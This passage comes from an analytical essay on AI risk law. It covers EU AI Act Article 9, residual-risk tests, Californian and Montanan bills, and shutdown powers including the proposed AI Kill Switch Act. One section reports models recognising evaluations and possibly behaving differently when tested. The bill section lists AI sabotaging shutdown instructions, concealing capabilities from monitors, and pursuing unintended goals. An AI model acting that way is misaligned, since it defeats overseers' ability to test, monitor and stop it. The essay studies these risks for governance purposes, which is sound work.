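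A framework must also assign responsibility for risk inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four roles: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Separating these roles makes sense because a manager whose bonus depends on a launch date has an incentive to judge the model ready too soon.

According to the recitals of the July 2026 amendment, following the code creates no legal presumption that a provider complies with the Act, although providers may rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

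California's SB 53 also requires a framework and a report on each model, but both are public. In the framework, a large frontier developer must explain how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk, how it uses outside evaluators, and how its assessments affect its decision to release a model. Every frontier developer must publish a *transparency report* when it releases a new model, on matters such as intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must add summaries of their risk assessments and describe what outside evaluators did. They may black out trade secrets and details that would endanger security. They must also send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from using their models internally, since an accident could happen before any release.

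European officials therefore receive a fuller file than the summary available to the public in California, though any outside researcher can criticise that summary. Neither law requires developers to get official approval before release.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) similarly recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment when harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, with thresholds set in advance. Governments may struggle to check such tests. The report compared 24 countries and found that most were weaker at technical evaluation and verification than at setting up institutions.

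### How well assessments predict harm

Nobody can yet compare Article 9 assessments with later incidents, because the duty to make them has not taken effect. The nearest large body of evidence comes from *model cards*, the descriptions that developers publish alongside their models. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected about 460,000 of them from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. They compared the risks that developers listed with 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database, which relies on news reports.

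| Type of risk or harm | Share of the risks developers listed | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| Technical failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |

Developers covered bias and technical failure reasonably well, and these together account for about half of the incidents. They largely overlooked people who use AI to harm others, although fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone made up 15% of the incidents. Academic researchers did better than developers on malicious use, which made up 17% of the risks they described.

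These figures are only a rough guide to how Article 9 will work. Model cards are voluntary, and hobbyists write many of them. Journalists are more likely to report a faked video of a politician than a hiring tool that quietly rejects people, so the database probably overstates the share of malicious use. Rao and colleagues also compared two large collections without checking whether any developer had foreseen the harm its own model later caused. Still, these weaknesses probably don't fully explain the difference between 4% and 22%.

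The blind spot matters because the law has a similar one. Someone who clones a voice to defraud a pensioner is usually misusing a general-purpose tool that is not high-risk, so Article 9 of the AI Act doesn't apply. Unless the model has systemic risk, its provider has no duty under the Act to assess that danger. Under California law, the harm is far too small to count as catastrophic.

Developers could improve their lists of risks by starting from past incidents. *RiskLens* (2026) describes a system that compares a new product with recorded incidents and suggests relevant ones. A provider of hiring software, for example, would see how earlier hiring tools failed before writing its own list. This can help only with kinds of harm that have already been recorded.

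Canada has more experience with published assessments. A directive that dates from 2019, according to *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), requires federal agencies to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for automated decision systems. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that since 2023 agencies have also had to publish the assessment and the findings of a peer review before launch. For the assessment, officials answer a questionnaire, and the score from their answers places the system on one of four levels. Higher levels require stricter safeguards.

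In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared what applicants for Canadian visitor visas wrote on Reddit with the published assessment of a system that sorts their applications by risk. The assessment described procedures and safeguards but did not adequately capture the burden of waiting, which can disrupt people's work and family lives. Applicants also could not work out how officials reached decisions, and exchanged theories with strangers. Das and colleagues note that disclosure can create "an appearance of accountability" while leaving such gaps.

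People who discuss their visas on Reddit are probably more frustrated than most applicants, and the study does not establish how many people the delays harmed or whether the algorithm caused the delays. But it identifies a harm that the officials' questionnaire handled badly. The officials could have learned about it beforehand by asking applicants.

### When a model recognises the test

Even a well-designed test misleads if the system behaves differently in use. Volkswagen's diesel cars met emission limits in the laboratory because their software detected the test and cut emissions until it ended. Volkswagen did this deliberately, but a large language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models can often recognise tests, and offers a tool for measuring how easily they recognise a given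 one.

Some models mention in their reasoning that they suspect they are being tested. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did so in roughly 9% of the transcripts from one alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend. The model may have suspected a test in more of the transcripts, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

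It is less clear that recognising a test changes what models do. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots in hazardous situations and found that recognition had no systematic influence on outcomes overall. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. It may have behaved more safely because it suspected a test, or an obviously staged hazard may have both made it suspicious and made the danger easier to see. In one episode, a model concluded that it was in a simulation, considered refusing to pour a liquid, and then poured it anyway.

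Researchers can separate the two explanations by inserting or deleting a model's thoughts about being tested while leaving the task unchanged. The results conflict. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one experiment in which these edits changed how often a model took covert actions, and another, on open-weight reasoning models, in which they had at most small effects on the models' answers.

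Suspicion that a model recognises a test can be enough to make an assessment unusable. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test. That was the honest decision, since a good result might have shown only how the model behaves when it thinks it is being tested.

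A hiring tool built on a large language model might be able to detect that it is being tested, which a simple ranking tool cannot do. Its provider can make the test harder to detect by using real applications in their usual format. Article 9 also allows testing in real-world conditions with certain safeguards. Providers of frontier models have a harder task, because they cannot safely let a model attempt a real cyberattack to see whether it would.

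### Does assessment become paperwork?

Critics of these duties fear that companies will produce documents without making their systems safer. A provider that certifies itself has good reasons to find few problems, since every risk it lists creates work and could help a claimant in court. Model cards show how little information such documents can contain. Only 14% of the cards that Rao and colleagues collected had a section on risk, and in more than four-fifths of those sections the developer had not filled in the information requested in the template.

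The comparison is a little unfair to Article 9. A developer loses nothing by leaving a model card blank, whereas a high-risk provider must produce signed test results that an authority can demand. More importantly, a system can fail a test that has a threshold. The hiring tool's first version did, and the company had to change it, which careful wording would not have achieved. However, the company could have avoided the change by setting its threshold at 0.60. It would have had to justify 0.60 in the documentation, but a weak justification would have been challenged only if someone at an authority read it and objected.

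Defenders of assessment also argue that its successes are invisible. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) points out that after a thorough audit before deployment, developers often correct the faults before the public hears of them. This is plausible, and it means incident databases understate the value of assessments. But an assessment that achieved nothing would leave no public trace either, so the argument can't show that assessments work.

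Outside audits provide better evidence. In the 2018 Gender Shades study, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that identifies people's gender from photographs. The software misclassified up to 35% of darker-skinned women but fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men. *Can AI be Auditable?* cites the study as an audit that led to improvements. It also describes audits that revealed discrimination by an algorithm at DUO, the Dutch student-finance agency, for which a minister apologised in 2024. Outsiders found both faults after launch, but comparing results by group beforehand could have exposed them.

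The critics are therefore right to distrust self-certification when nobody else looks at the results. Requiring a notified body to assess every hiring tool would be expensive, and there may not be enough notified bodies. Authorities could instead rerun the tests of a random sample of providers each year, so that any provider might have to defend its figures. Once incident reporting begins, they can also compare each serious incident with the risks the provider listed before the sale.

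## How much remaining risk the law accepts

Testing never removes every risk, so someone has to decide when a product is safe enough to sell. The do-no-harm principle allows some risk. Article 9(5) of the AI Act accepts *residual risk*, the risk that remains after the provider has taken all its protective measures, if it "is judged to be acceptable". The remaining risk from each hazard and the overall remaining risk of the system must both meet this condition.

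### Who judges, and against what

The Act doesn't specify who judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. In practice the provider decides first, and a notified body, if one takes part, reviews its reasoning. A market surveillance authority may review it later, and a court can overrule the authority. By then the system may have hurt someone, and people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was. A provider therefore has good reason to record its reasoning before selling the system.

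The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but sets no acceptable figure for either, so those who judge the remaining risk have no set level to judge it against. Article 9 also doesn't settle whether they may take a safeguard's cost or a product's benefits into account.

Technical standards probably won't fill this gap. In May 2026, the European standards bodies sent their members a draft standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), for comment. According to the German standards institute's summary, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), the draft would require providers to set "objective criteria for risk acceptability" but doesn't specify acceptable levels.

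Article 9(3) limits the whole article to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce. Read literally, it excludes grave risks that nobody can reduce, so nobody has to judge whether they are acceptable. Legislators are very unlikely to have wanted that. Teichmann takes the more sensible view that a provider should not release a system whose risk remains unacceptable even with state-of-the-art measures.

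### Four tests

Under a test of *technical feasibility*, a provider must take every protective measure that engineers can build, whatever it costs. Article 9(5) uses this phrase for measures in a system's design and development. The Commission's 2021 proposal used "as far as possible" instead, which closely followed the wording of the EU's medical-device rules.

*Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) describes how that wording worked for medical devices. In 2010 the Commission objected to a standard that let manufacturers consider costs. The standards body ISO then clarified that European manufacturers had to reduce risks without regard to economics. The industry group for notified bodies reported that it was now unclear where to stop reducing risk. Some consultants told their clients to keep the cost calculation in a separate document.

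A second test, from British law, requires a risk to be *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP). In a 1949 case about a miner killed when part of an unsupported roadway collapsed, the Court of Appeal held that an employer may refuse a safeguard only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Fraser and Bello y Villarino note that some risk managers accept more disproportionate costs when the risk is greater, and they think this approach suits AI, which can fail rarely but disastrously.

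Under a *cost-benefit balance*, the provider adopts a safeguard only if the harm it prevents outweighs its cost and any benefits lost. Common-law courts weigh similar factors in negligence cases: how likely and how severe the harm was, what a precaution would have cost, and how much it would have reduced the activity's usefulness.

A *fixed ceiling* sets a maximum level of risk. Aircraft designers, for example, must show that they expect a catastrophic failure less than once in a billion flight hours. A product above the ceiling may not go on sale, however useful it is, but a manufacturer that meets the ceiling doesn't have to reduce the risk further.

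### The tests applied to emergency calls

Suppose a region receives a million emergency calls a year and buys software that ranks them by urgency. The software prevents 300 serious injuries a year because ambulances reach the right people sooner. But it also ranks some urgent calls too low, which leads to 40 serious injuries that human dispatchers would have prevented. The provider can add three safeguards, one after the other.

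| Safeguard | Yearly cost | Injuries averted | Benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on calls with poor sound | €2 million | 10 | None |
| A second model that checks every low ranking | €8 million | 12 | 2 injuries no longer prevented, because of delays |
| Five more models, any of which can raise a call's priority | €30 million | 4 | 6 injuries no longer prevented, because of needless ambulance trips |

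If avoiding one serious injury is worth €500,000, retraining brings €5 million of benefit at a cost of €2 million, so it easily passes a cost-benefit test.

The second model prevents injuries worth €6 million. It costs €8 million, plus €1 million for the two injuries that the software no longer prevents. The total of €9 million exceeds the benefit, so the model fails the cost-benefit test. ALARP would still require the provider to add it, because the cost is only 1.5 times the benefit, and this example assumes that a cost is "grossly disproportionate" when it is more than three times the benefit.

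The five extra models cost €33 million in total and avert injuries worth €2 million, so their cost is grossly disproportionate to their benefit. Only the test of technical feasibility requires them, even though they lead to six injuries for every four they avert.

A ceiling of 50 injuries per million calls requires no safeguards, not even the retraining, because the software met it from the start.

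| Test | Safeguards required | Yearly cost | Injuries from low rankings | Net injuries prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technically feasible | All three | €40 million | 14 | 278 |
| ALARP | First two | €10 million | 18 | 280 |
| Cost-benefit balance | Retraining only | €2 million | 30 | 270 |
| Ceiling of 50 per million calls | None | €0 | 40 | 260 |

The test that looks strictest is not the safest here, because it ignores the last safeguard's effect on other callers. The results also depend heavily on figures that someone has to choose. If avoiding an injury is valued at €1 million, the second model also passes the cost-benefit test. If the ceiling is 10 injuries per million calls, the region can't use the software even with all three safeguards, and about 280 more people a year suffer serious injuries.

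Medical-device law avoids the absurd result of the feasibility test by requiring manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". ISO's guidance gives the example of an electrosurgical unit, which would be less dangerous at low power but would no longer work. The AI Act omits this qualification. A provider could still refuse to add the five extra models by arguing that late ambulances are also a hazard and that the system's overall risk must be acceptable. But this argument doesn't justify refusing a safeguard whose only drawback is its high cost.

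### Which test does the Act contain?

Fraser and Bello y Villarino argued, before the final text existed, that reducing risk "as far as possible" is unworkable because a provider can always add one more measure. Providers would therefore stop at the "state of the art", which may mean whatever the large technology companies do. Google had just announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted, in order to keep up with OpenAI.

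Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred the European Parliament's amendments, which would have required providers to judge risks "reasonably", weigh safeguards against a system's benefits and, where relevant, involve experts and outside stakeholders. They admitted that a company's engineers are questionable judges of how much risk society should tolerate, especially when the company saves money by tolerating more. To address this, they proposed resolving uncertainty in favour of caution and having public authorities guide the judgment. They suggested ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") as a compromise.

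The final text contains Parliament's phrase "as far as technically feasible" and limits the article to risks that a provider can reasonably reduce. But it leaves out the weighing of benefits, the stakeholders, and the word "reasonably" in the sentence on acceptability.

Teichmann nevertheless reads ALARP into the final Act, based on the Act's combination of precaution and proportionality. On this view, banned practices pose intolerable risks and minimal-risk systems are broadly acceptable. High-risk systems fall in between, and are tolerable only once further risk reduction would be grossly disproportionate to its benefits. The reading is workable, and it gives the best result in the emergency-call example. But a provider can't be sure that a court would agree, because neither "reasonably practicable" nor "grossly disproportionate" appears in Article 9, and the study Teichmann cites for the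 test is about investment risk.

Ebers, who also criticised the Act's fixed risk categories, doubts that the Act allows such weighing. Ebers argues that a truly risk-based law must compare a system's dangers with its benefits, including what society loses by not using it, whereas the AI Act covers almost only dangers. For example, some opaque medical AI systems are more accurate than systems whose reasoning doctors can follow. Medical-device law lets a manufacturer show that the accuracy outweighs the opacity, but it is unclear whether the AI Act does. Ebers wants authorities and courts to interpret the Act to include this weighing, based on the EU principle that laws must not impose burdens out of proportion to their aims. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, supported the research, although Ebers describes the research as independent.

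The word "acceptable" in Article 9 leaves room for considering benefits, although Ebers is right that the article never mentions them. People rarely accept a risk without asking what they get in return. For example, a region might accept 18 injuries a year from software that prevents 298, but it would not accept the same number from a video game.

These authors would probably all agree that the provider does not need the five extra models. They are more likely to disagree about the second model, which ALARP requires and a simple balance of costs and benefits does not. ALARP is the better reading because the Act sets ambitious goals for safety and does not mention price. It gives safety extra weight without requiring a provider to spend €30 million a year to avert injuries worth €2 million.

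### When the remaining risk is a violation of rights

All four tests treat harm as an amount. That makes sense for a lift or a kettle, but less so for risks to fundamental rights, which Article 9 also covers. A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) calls the acceptance of residual risk "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights".

Suppose the emergency software has its first two safeguards, and 18 injuries a year remain. Nine of them happen to callers who speak the local language poorly, although these callers make only 50,000 of the million calls. Their injury rate is 19 times as high as everyone else's, at 180 per million calls against 9.5. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on grounds including language and ethnic origin. If the software discriminates unlawfully, halving the gap would not by itself make it lawful.

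Ebers makes this objection too, drawing on the legal scholars Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave. Violations can differ in scale and blameworthiness, but this doesn't mean anyone can neatly rank them from trivial to serious. An action is either lawful or unlawful. A right also belongs to a particular person, while risk analysis mostly uses averages. The average of 18 injuries per million calls doesn't show the 180, and a man who waited too long for an ambulance because of his accent isn't helped by the software preventing 298 other injuries.

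This objection is in tension with Ebers's other criticism. Letting providers weigh benefits more freely would make it easier for them to justify harm to a few people. If rights rule out such trade-offs, Article 9 is too lax. Ebers acknowledges that risk-based rules usually need other rules alongside them.

Defenders of Article 9 can reply that European law already weighs rights. Under Article 52(1) of the Charter, a law may limit most rights if it respects their essence and if the limit is necessary and proportionate to a public aim or to protecting the rights of others. For example, when the police search a house with a proper warrant, they interfere with the owner's right to privacy but do not violate it. Whether an interference is lawful therefore often depends on weighing how much it limits the right against how much it serves its purpose.

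This distinction affects what counts as harm. *Real World Cases of Annex III AI Act applications that posed risks* (MacLaren, Ceross and colleagues, 2024) defines harm as an interference with a fundamental right. By that definition, some harms are lawful because the interference is sufficiently justified.

Discrimination law has a similar test for rules that look neutral but put one group at a disadvantage. Such rules are lawful if they pursue a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Saving lives is a legitimate aim, and the software serves it. But if the provider could, at little expense, pass calls from people who struggle with the language to a human dispatcher, the gap is unnecessary and the region can't justify it. This test can be stricter than a cost-benefit balance, because the region must look for a less harmful method even when its current one does more good than harm.

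However, the Charter allows no exceptions to some rights, such as the right not to be tortured. Limits on other rights need a basis in law, and the EU's Court of Justice held in *Schrems II* (2020) that this law must itself define how far the limits go. The phrase "judged to be acceptable" in Article 9(5) does not define this, so the article can hardly authorise a provider to limit anyone's rights.

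The proportionality test also fits mistakes badly. Unlike a police search, ranking an emergency call about a heart attack last because of the caller's accent serves no purpose. Proportionality may justify using an imperfect system, but not its individual mistakes. And a court can hear the person whose rights it is weighing, whereas a provider weighs strangers' rights against its own costs.

A provider should therefore first ask whether the harm it expects would break other laws that apply alongside the AI Act. If the software would discriminate unlawfully, the remaining risk is unacceptable, however much the software saves. The four tests can help only with harms that those other laws don't prohibit.

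The remaining risk includes the chance of a violation, which is a matter of degree even if the violation itself is not. Every country's courts sometimes convict innocent people. Societies accept that risk because they can't hold trials without it, but they still treat each wrongful conviction as unacceptable and offer appeals and compensation. Similarly, a provider can defend a small remaining chance of violating rights if it keeps trying to reduce that chance and the people affected can get a remedy.

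### Who bears the remaining risk

A patient who agrees to surgery accepts its risks in exchange for a likely benefit, but emergency callers have not agreed to the software's risks. They bear the remaining risk, while the provider earns money from the software and the region may save money.

Article 9 gives these callers little say. Providers must consider whether a system is likely to harm children and, where appropriate, other vulnerable groups, but don't have to consult the people in those groups. Neither the 2021 proposal nor the final Article 9 required anyone to tell the callers about residual risks. The proposal would have required providers to tell "users", by which it meant the organisations that operate a system, while the final version relies on the general duty to give deployers information.

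People affected by AI also have trouble influencing the standards. Fraser and Bello y Villarino report that civil-society groups lack the money to take part, face restrictive eligibility rules and have little influence once they join. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has received one about transparency and the mix of experts in the committee that writes the AI Act's standards. Wider membership would help, but callers would still have no say in the acceptable level of risk as long as the draft leaves that level to each provider.

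The European Commission could improve matters without new legislation, because the Act lets it issue guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems. The EU's rights agency, FRA, interviewed developers, sellers and users of AI for *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and called for practical guidance on applying the Act. The Commission could advise providers to consult the most exposed groups before setting a limit on remaining risk, and to publish the remaining risk for each group.

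It could also recommend combining two of the tests by setting a maximum risk for every group and requiring providers to reduce risk below that ceiling as far as reasonably practicable (ALARP). The emergency software causes an average of 18 injuries per million calls, but 180 among callers who speak the language poorly, so it would fail a ceiling of 50 for that group. The provider would have to reduce the risk to those callers before the sale, for instance by sending their calls to a human dispatcher. Migrants' associations could also argue that 50 is too high, which they can't do while the figure exists only in the provider's files.

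## What the law means by shutting an AI system down

A provider may judge a system's remaining risk acceptable and turn out to be wrong. Someone then has to stop the system. American politicians call the means of doing so a "kill switch", which suggests a single button, but the laws and bills on the subject describe at least six different acts:

- A person on duty halts one system in a safe state.
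- A deployer suspends its own use of a system.
- A provider disables, withdraws or recalls its product.
- A national authority orders a company to withdraw or recall a product.
- The European Commission restricts a general-purpose model in the EU.
- A developer stops every copy of a model that it controls.

The EU AI Act provides for all of these except stopping every copy, which is the act that American legislators have concentrated on.

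### Stopping a high-risk system

Suppose the emergency-call software receives a faulty update and starts ranking calls from mobile phones last. A dispatcher will probably notice first, and can use the "stop" button or similar procedure that Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act requires the provider to build in. The software must then halt in a safe state. What counts as safe depends on the system. A crane might drop its load if it merely lost power. The call software should pass waiting calls to the dispatchers in order of arrival, without losing any.

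The dispatcher's stop button shuts down one installation and leaves other customers' software running. Under Article 26 of the EU AI Act, the region, as deployer, must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, so the dispatcher should not have to find a manager before pressing the button. The Act doesn't specify when to press it. It also requires these means of oversight only "as appropriate and proportionate", so the maker of a tool that ranks job applications once a week could argue that a recruiter who can ignore the ranking doesn't need a stop button.

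Under Article 26(5), the region must itself suspend use of the software if it has reason to consider that the software may present a risk even when dispatchers follow the instructions. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. Under EU product-safety law, a product presents a risk if it could cause harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its purpose. The region must therefore judge whether the risk is acceptable, as the provider did under Article 9, but with less information and less time.

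The software prevents 298 serious injuries a year, so two months without it would mean about 50 more. The region would do better to send only the mobile calls straight to dispatchers. But Article 26 refers to suspending the use of "that system", and it is unclear whether suspending one function would be enough.

Only the provider can reach all its customers. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to consider that its system does not conform to the Act must immediately bring it into conformity or, as appropriate, withdraw, disable or recall it. *Withdrawal* keeps a system that is still in the supply chain from reaching new customers. *Recall* applies to systems that deployers already have, and includes getting them back, taking them out of service or disabling them. The provider can disable the call software everywhere within minutes if it runs on the provider's servers, but may need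 the regions' help if each region runs its own copy. After a faulty update, the sensible correction is usually to restore the previous version, which lets everyone keep using the software.

Article 20 requires a provider to act when its system breaks the rules, whether or not the system has hurt anyone. If a system meets every requirement of the Act and still presents a risk, the provider must investigate the causes and inform the authorities, but Article 20 doesn't oblige it to stop the system. Article 82 lets the market surveillance authority require measures in that case.

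Under Article 79, the authority evaluates the AI system and, if it doesn't comply, orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. The authority sets a deadline of at most 15 working days. If the company does too little, the authority must restrict or ban the system on its national market, or have it withdrawn or recalled. It then notifies the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified and the other countries must act against the system too.

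This procedure suits a defective product better than an emergency. The authority may set a one-day deadline, but it has to evaluate the software first, and the software keeps ranking heart attacks last in the meantime. In the first hours, callers depend on the dispatcher and the region.

None of these duties binds the provider or the region before December 2027, but authorities can already use Article 79 against banned practices.

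### Restricting a general-purpose model

When a fault lies in a large language model that many products share, recalling the products one by one makes little sense. Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask the model's provider to restrict its availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026. The Act calls this a "request", but the Commission can fine a provider that refuses.

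The Commission may start with a "structured dialogue", in which the provider can offer to reduce the risk by other means. For example, the provider could offer to switch off the model's ability to run programs, which would leave the call software working. If the Commission is satisfied, it can make the offer binding and close the matter.

Article 93 is rather loose about when the Commission can act. The Commission may demand measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The article sets no such condition for the more drastic steps of restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, which need only meet the general requirement that a request be necessary and appropriate. A court would probably expect at least as much evidence for a withdrawal as for a milder measure, because EU authorities must act proportionately.

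Article 93 also covers only the EU market, so a provider that withdraws its model there can continue to run it in the United States for American customers. To stop a model that is itself doing damage, for instance by breaking into other companies' computers, someone has to halt every copy, wherever it runs. The AI Act doesn't expressly require the provider of a general-purpose model to be able to do that.

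### California's "full shutdown"

In 2024, California nearly enacted SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. Before training a large model, developers would have needed the ability to promptly carry out a "full shutdown". The bill would have applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million, and to some modified versions of them.

A full shutdown meant stopping the model's training, the model itself and all its derivatives, as far as the developer controlled them. By including training, Wiener covered models that become dangerous before release. Some companies publish their models' *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone can then download the weights and run a copy that the developer cannot stop. These companies could not have complied if a full shutdown had included copies outside their control.

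As a second safeguard, the bill would have required companies that rent out enough computing power to train such a model to be able to cut off the resources a customer was using to train or run it.

SB 1047 left the decision to carry out a shutdown mostly to the developer. The bill required developers to describe in a safety protocol when they would do so, and to take into account that a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. State officials could not have ordered a shutdown, but the attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction. According to the California Legislature's digest, an independent auditor would have checked every year, from 2026, whether the developer complied.

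Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. According to the think tank R Street, he objected that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of AI systems, regardless of where people used them. He was objecting to which models the bill covered, and a developer could address that objection and still keep the off switch.

When Wiener tried again with SB 53, the July 2025 version required developers to disclose whether they could shut down models under their control. The California State Assembly's analysis called this "a disclosure requirement only" and contrasted it with SB 1047. The law that Newsom signed two months later doesn't mention shutdown.

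### Montana's deleted clause

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 went through a similar change. The act mainly protects people's freedom to own and use computers from state restrictions. As introduced, the bill also had a shutdown clause, which required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure, such as a power station or a waterworks, to be able to disable the AI's control and return the facility to human control within a reasonable time.

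Legislators removed this clause before they passed the bill. The enacted version requires the deployer to write a reasonable risk management policy, taking into account a recognised framework such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A plan the deployer has already prepared under federal rules is enough. The policy may well include a way to return to manual control, but the act doesn't require one. Summaries that list a shutdown rule for Montana describe the earlier draft.

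Montana's original clause was closer to the EU's stop button than to SB 1047. It would have disconnected one AI system from one facility and left the underlying model running for everyone else. The act may make a broader shutdown harder, because the state can restrict the lawful use of computing resources only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. An order to stop a dangerous model could probably pass that test, but the state would have to defend it.

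### The AI Kill Switch Act

The US government has already caused a shutdown without a law on the subject. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce placed export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. It could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) explains. The department lifted the controls later that month.

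Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, considers export law an awkward tool for this. On 23 July 2026, he and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. They cited the Anthropic case and a recent breach by an OpenAI agent, although they had drafted the bill before that breach became public (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026).

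#### Who would have to comply

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to AI systems whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. It covers a company only if the company operates such a system or a product that incorporates one, offers the technology to others through a hosted service or something similar, and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from that technology in the previous year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

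The bill's definition could cover companies that train no models and leave out some that do, though its sponsors describe this as a duty on developers. A software company that builds a popular coding assistant on another firm's model could fall under the bill. A laboratory that trains a powerful model and uses it only internally would not, because it offers the model to nobody. SB 1047 would have covered that laboratory from the first day of training. A company that only publishes weights for download probably falls outside the bill too, because a download is not much like a hosted service.

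Which models a dollar threshold covers also depends on the price of computing. Suppose a cloud company charges $2.50 an hour for a chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 1.44 × 10¹⁸ an hour. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California and New York, then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs $174 million, so Lieu and Moran's bill covers the model. If the price of computing halves, the same training costs $87 million and the bill no longer covers it. SB 1047 had the same weakness. Lieu and Moran's bill could correct for this, because it would require the Department of Homeland Security to update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that. The department would consider, among other things, the burden on small businesses, what the systems can do and how companies release their weights.

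#### What companies would have to be able to do

Within the same 90 days, Homeland Security would have to issue rules requiring covered companies to maintain the technical ability to stop *inference* (running a trained model to produce answers), cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The bill doesn't define "shut down", so it is unclear what this adds to stopping inference and cutting off access. The term might include halting further training, which SB 1047 mentioned and this bill does not.

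According to the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), developers would have to be able to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down" a system. The bill itself is weaker on throttling. The department must *consider* requiring a graduated set of measures, from slower answers, less computing power or the loss of one capability to suspension and shutdown. It must also consider requiring companies to be able to move customers to a backup or an earlier version. It could decide not to require these milder options.

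Treating shutdown only as turning everything off would be a mistake, because a company with no other option will hesitate to use it. Homeland Security must at least consider that a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. If hospitals and power companies depend on a model, being able to return them to last month's version may be more useful than being able to cut them off.

#### When the government could give the order

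Homeland Security could order a company to act after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. It would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their consent. The bill lists four kinds of incident, all of them outside structured testing:

- someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- the system acts in a way its developer or operator did not intend, and causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
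- the system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the type of incident involving deaths or economic damage requires any harm, so the department could step in early against a model that hides what it is doing. But an incident must already have happened. If testers discovered that a model on sale could guide a novice through making a pathogen, and nobody had yet tried it, the department could not order a shutdown, because the emergency power, unlike the graduated measures, does not cover credible risks that have not yet led to an incident.

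The order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, and the department could order the company to suspend a few accounts instead of shutting the system down completely. As soon as practicable, the company must notify users where it can, confirm that it has carried out the order, and preserve the model's weights and operating records. The "kill switch" would therefore leave the model intact, and the company could restart it once the government allowed it. The department must verify compliance, for example by inspecting the site, and report to Congress.

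#### Review and penalties

Suppose the department orders a shutdown at noon on 1 March. The company has until noon on 3 March to ask for reconsideration, and must keep the model off in the meantime. If it asks on 3 March, the department has until 8 March to answer, and a request left unanswered counts as refused. The company also has 60 days from the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review it. The bill doesn't limit how long an order may last, so a company whose incident was minor might have to win in court before it can turn its model back on.

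A company that breaks the rules could pay up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, a company that barely meets the revenue condition would owe a full year of that revenue after 25 days. The department may impose a penalty only after giving the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing, but it can also refer a violation to the Attorney General, who can sue before the violation occurs. A trivial violation or technical defect does not count as a violation of the law if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it.

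#### Where the bill stands

The bill, now numbered H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. Otherwise, it lapses and must be reintroduced. It may then have a better chance in the House, because Democrats will control the chamber and have elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post there.

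### Newsom's executive order

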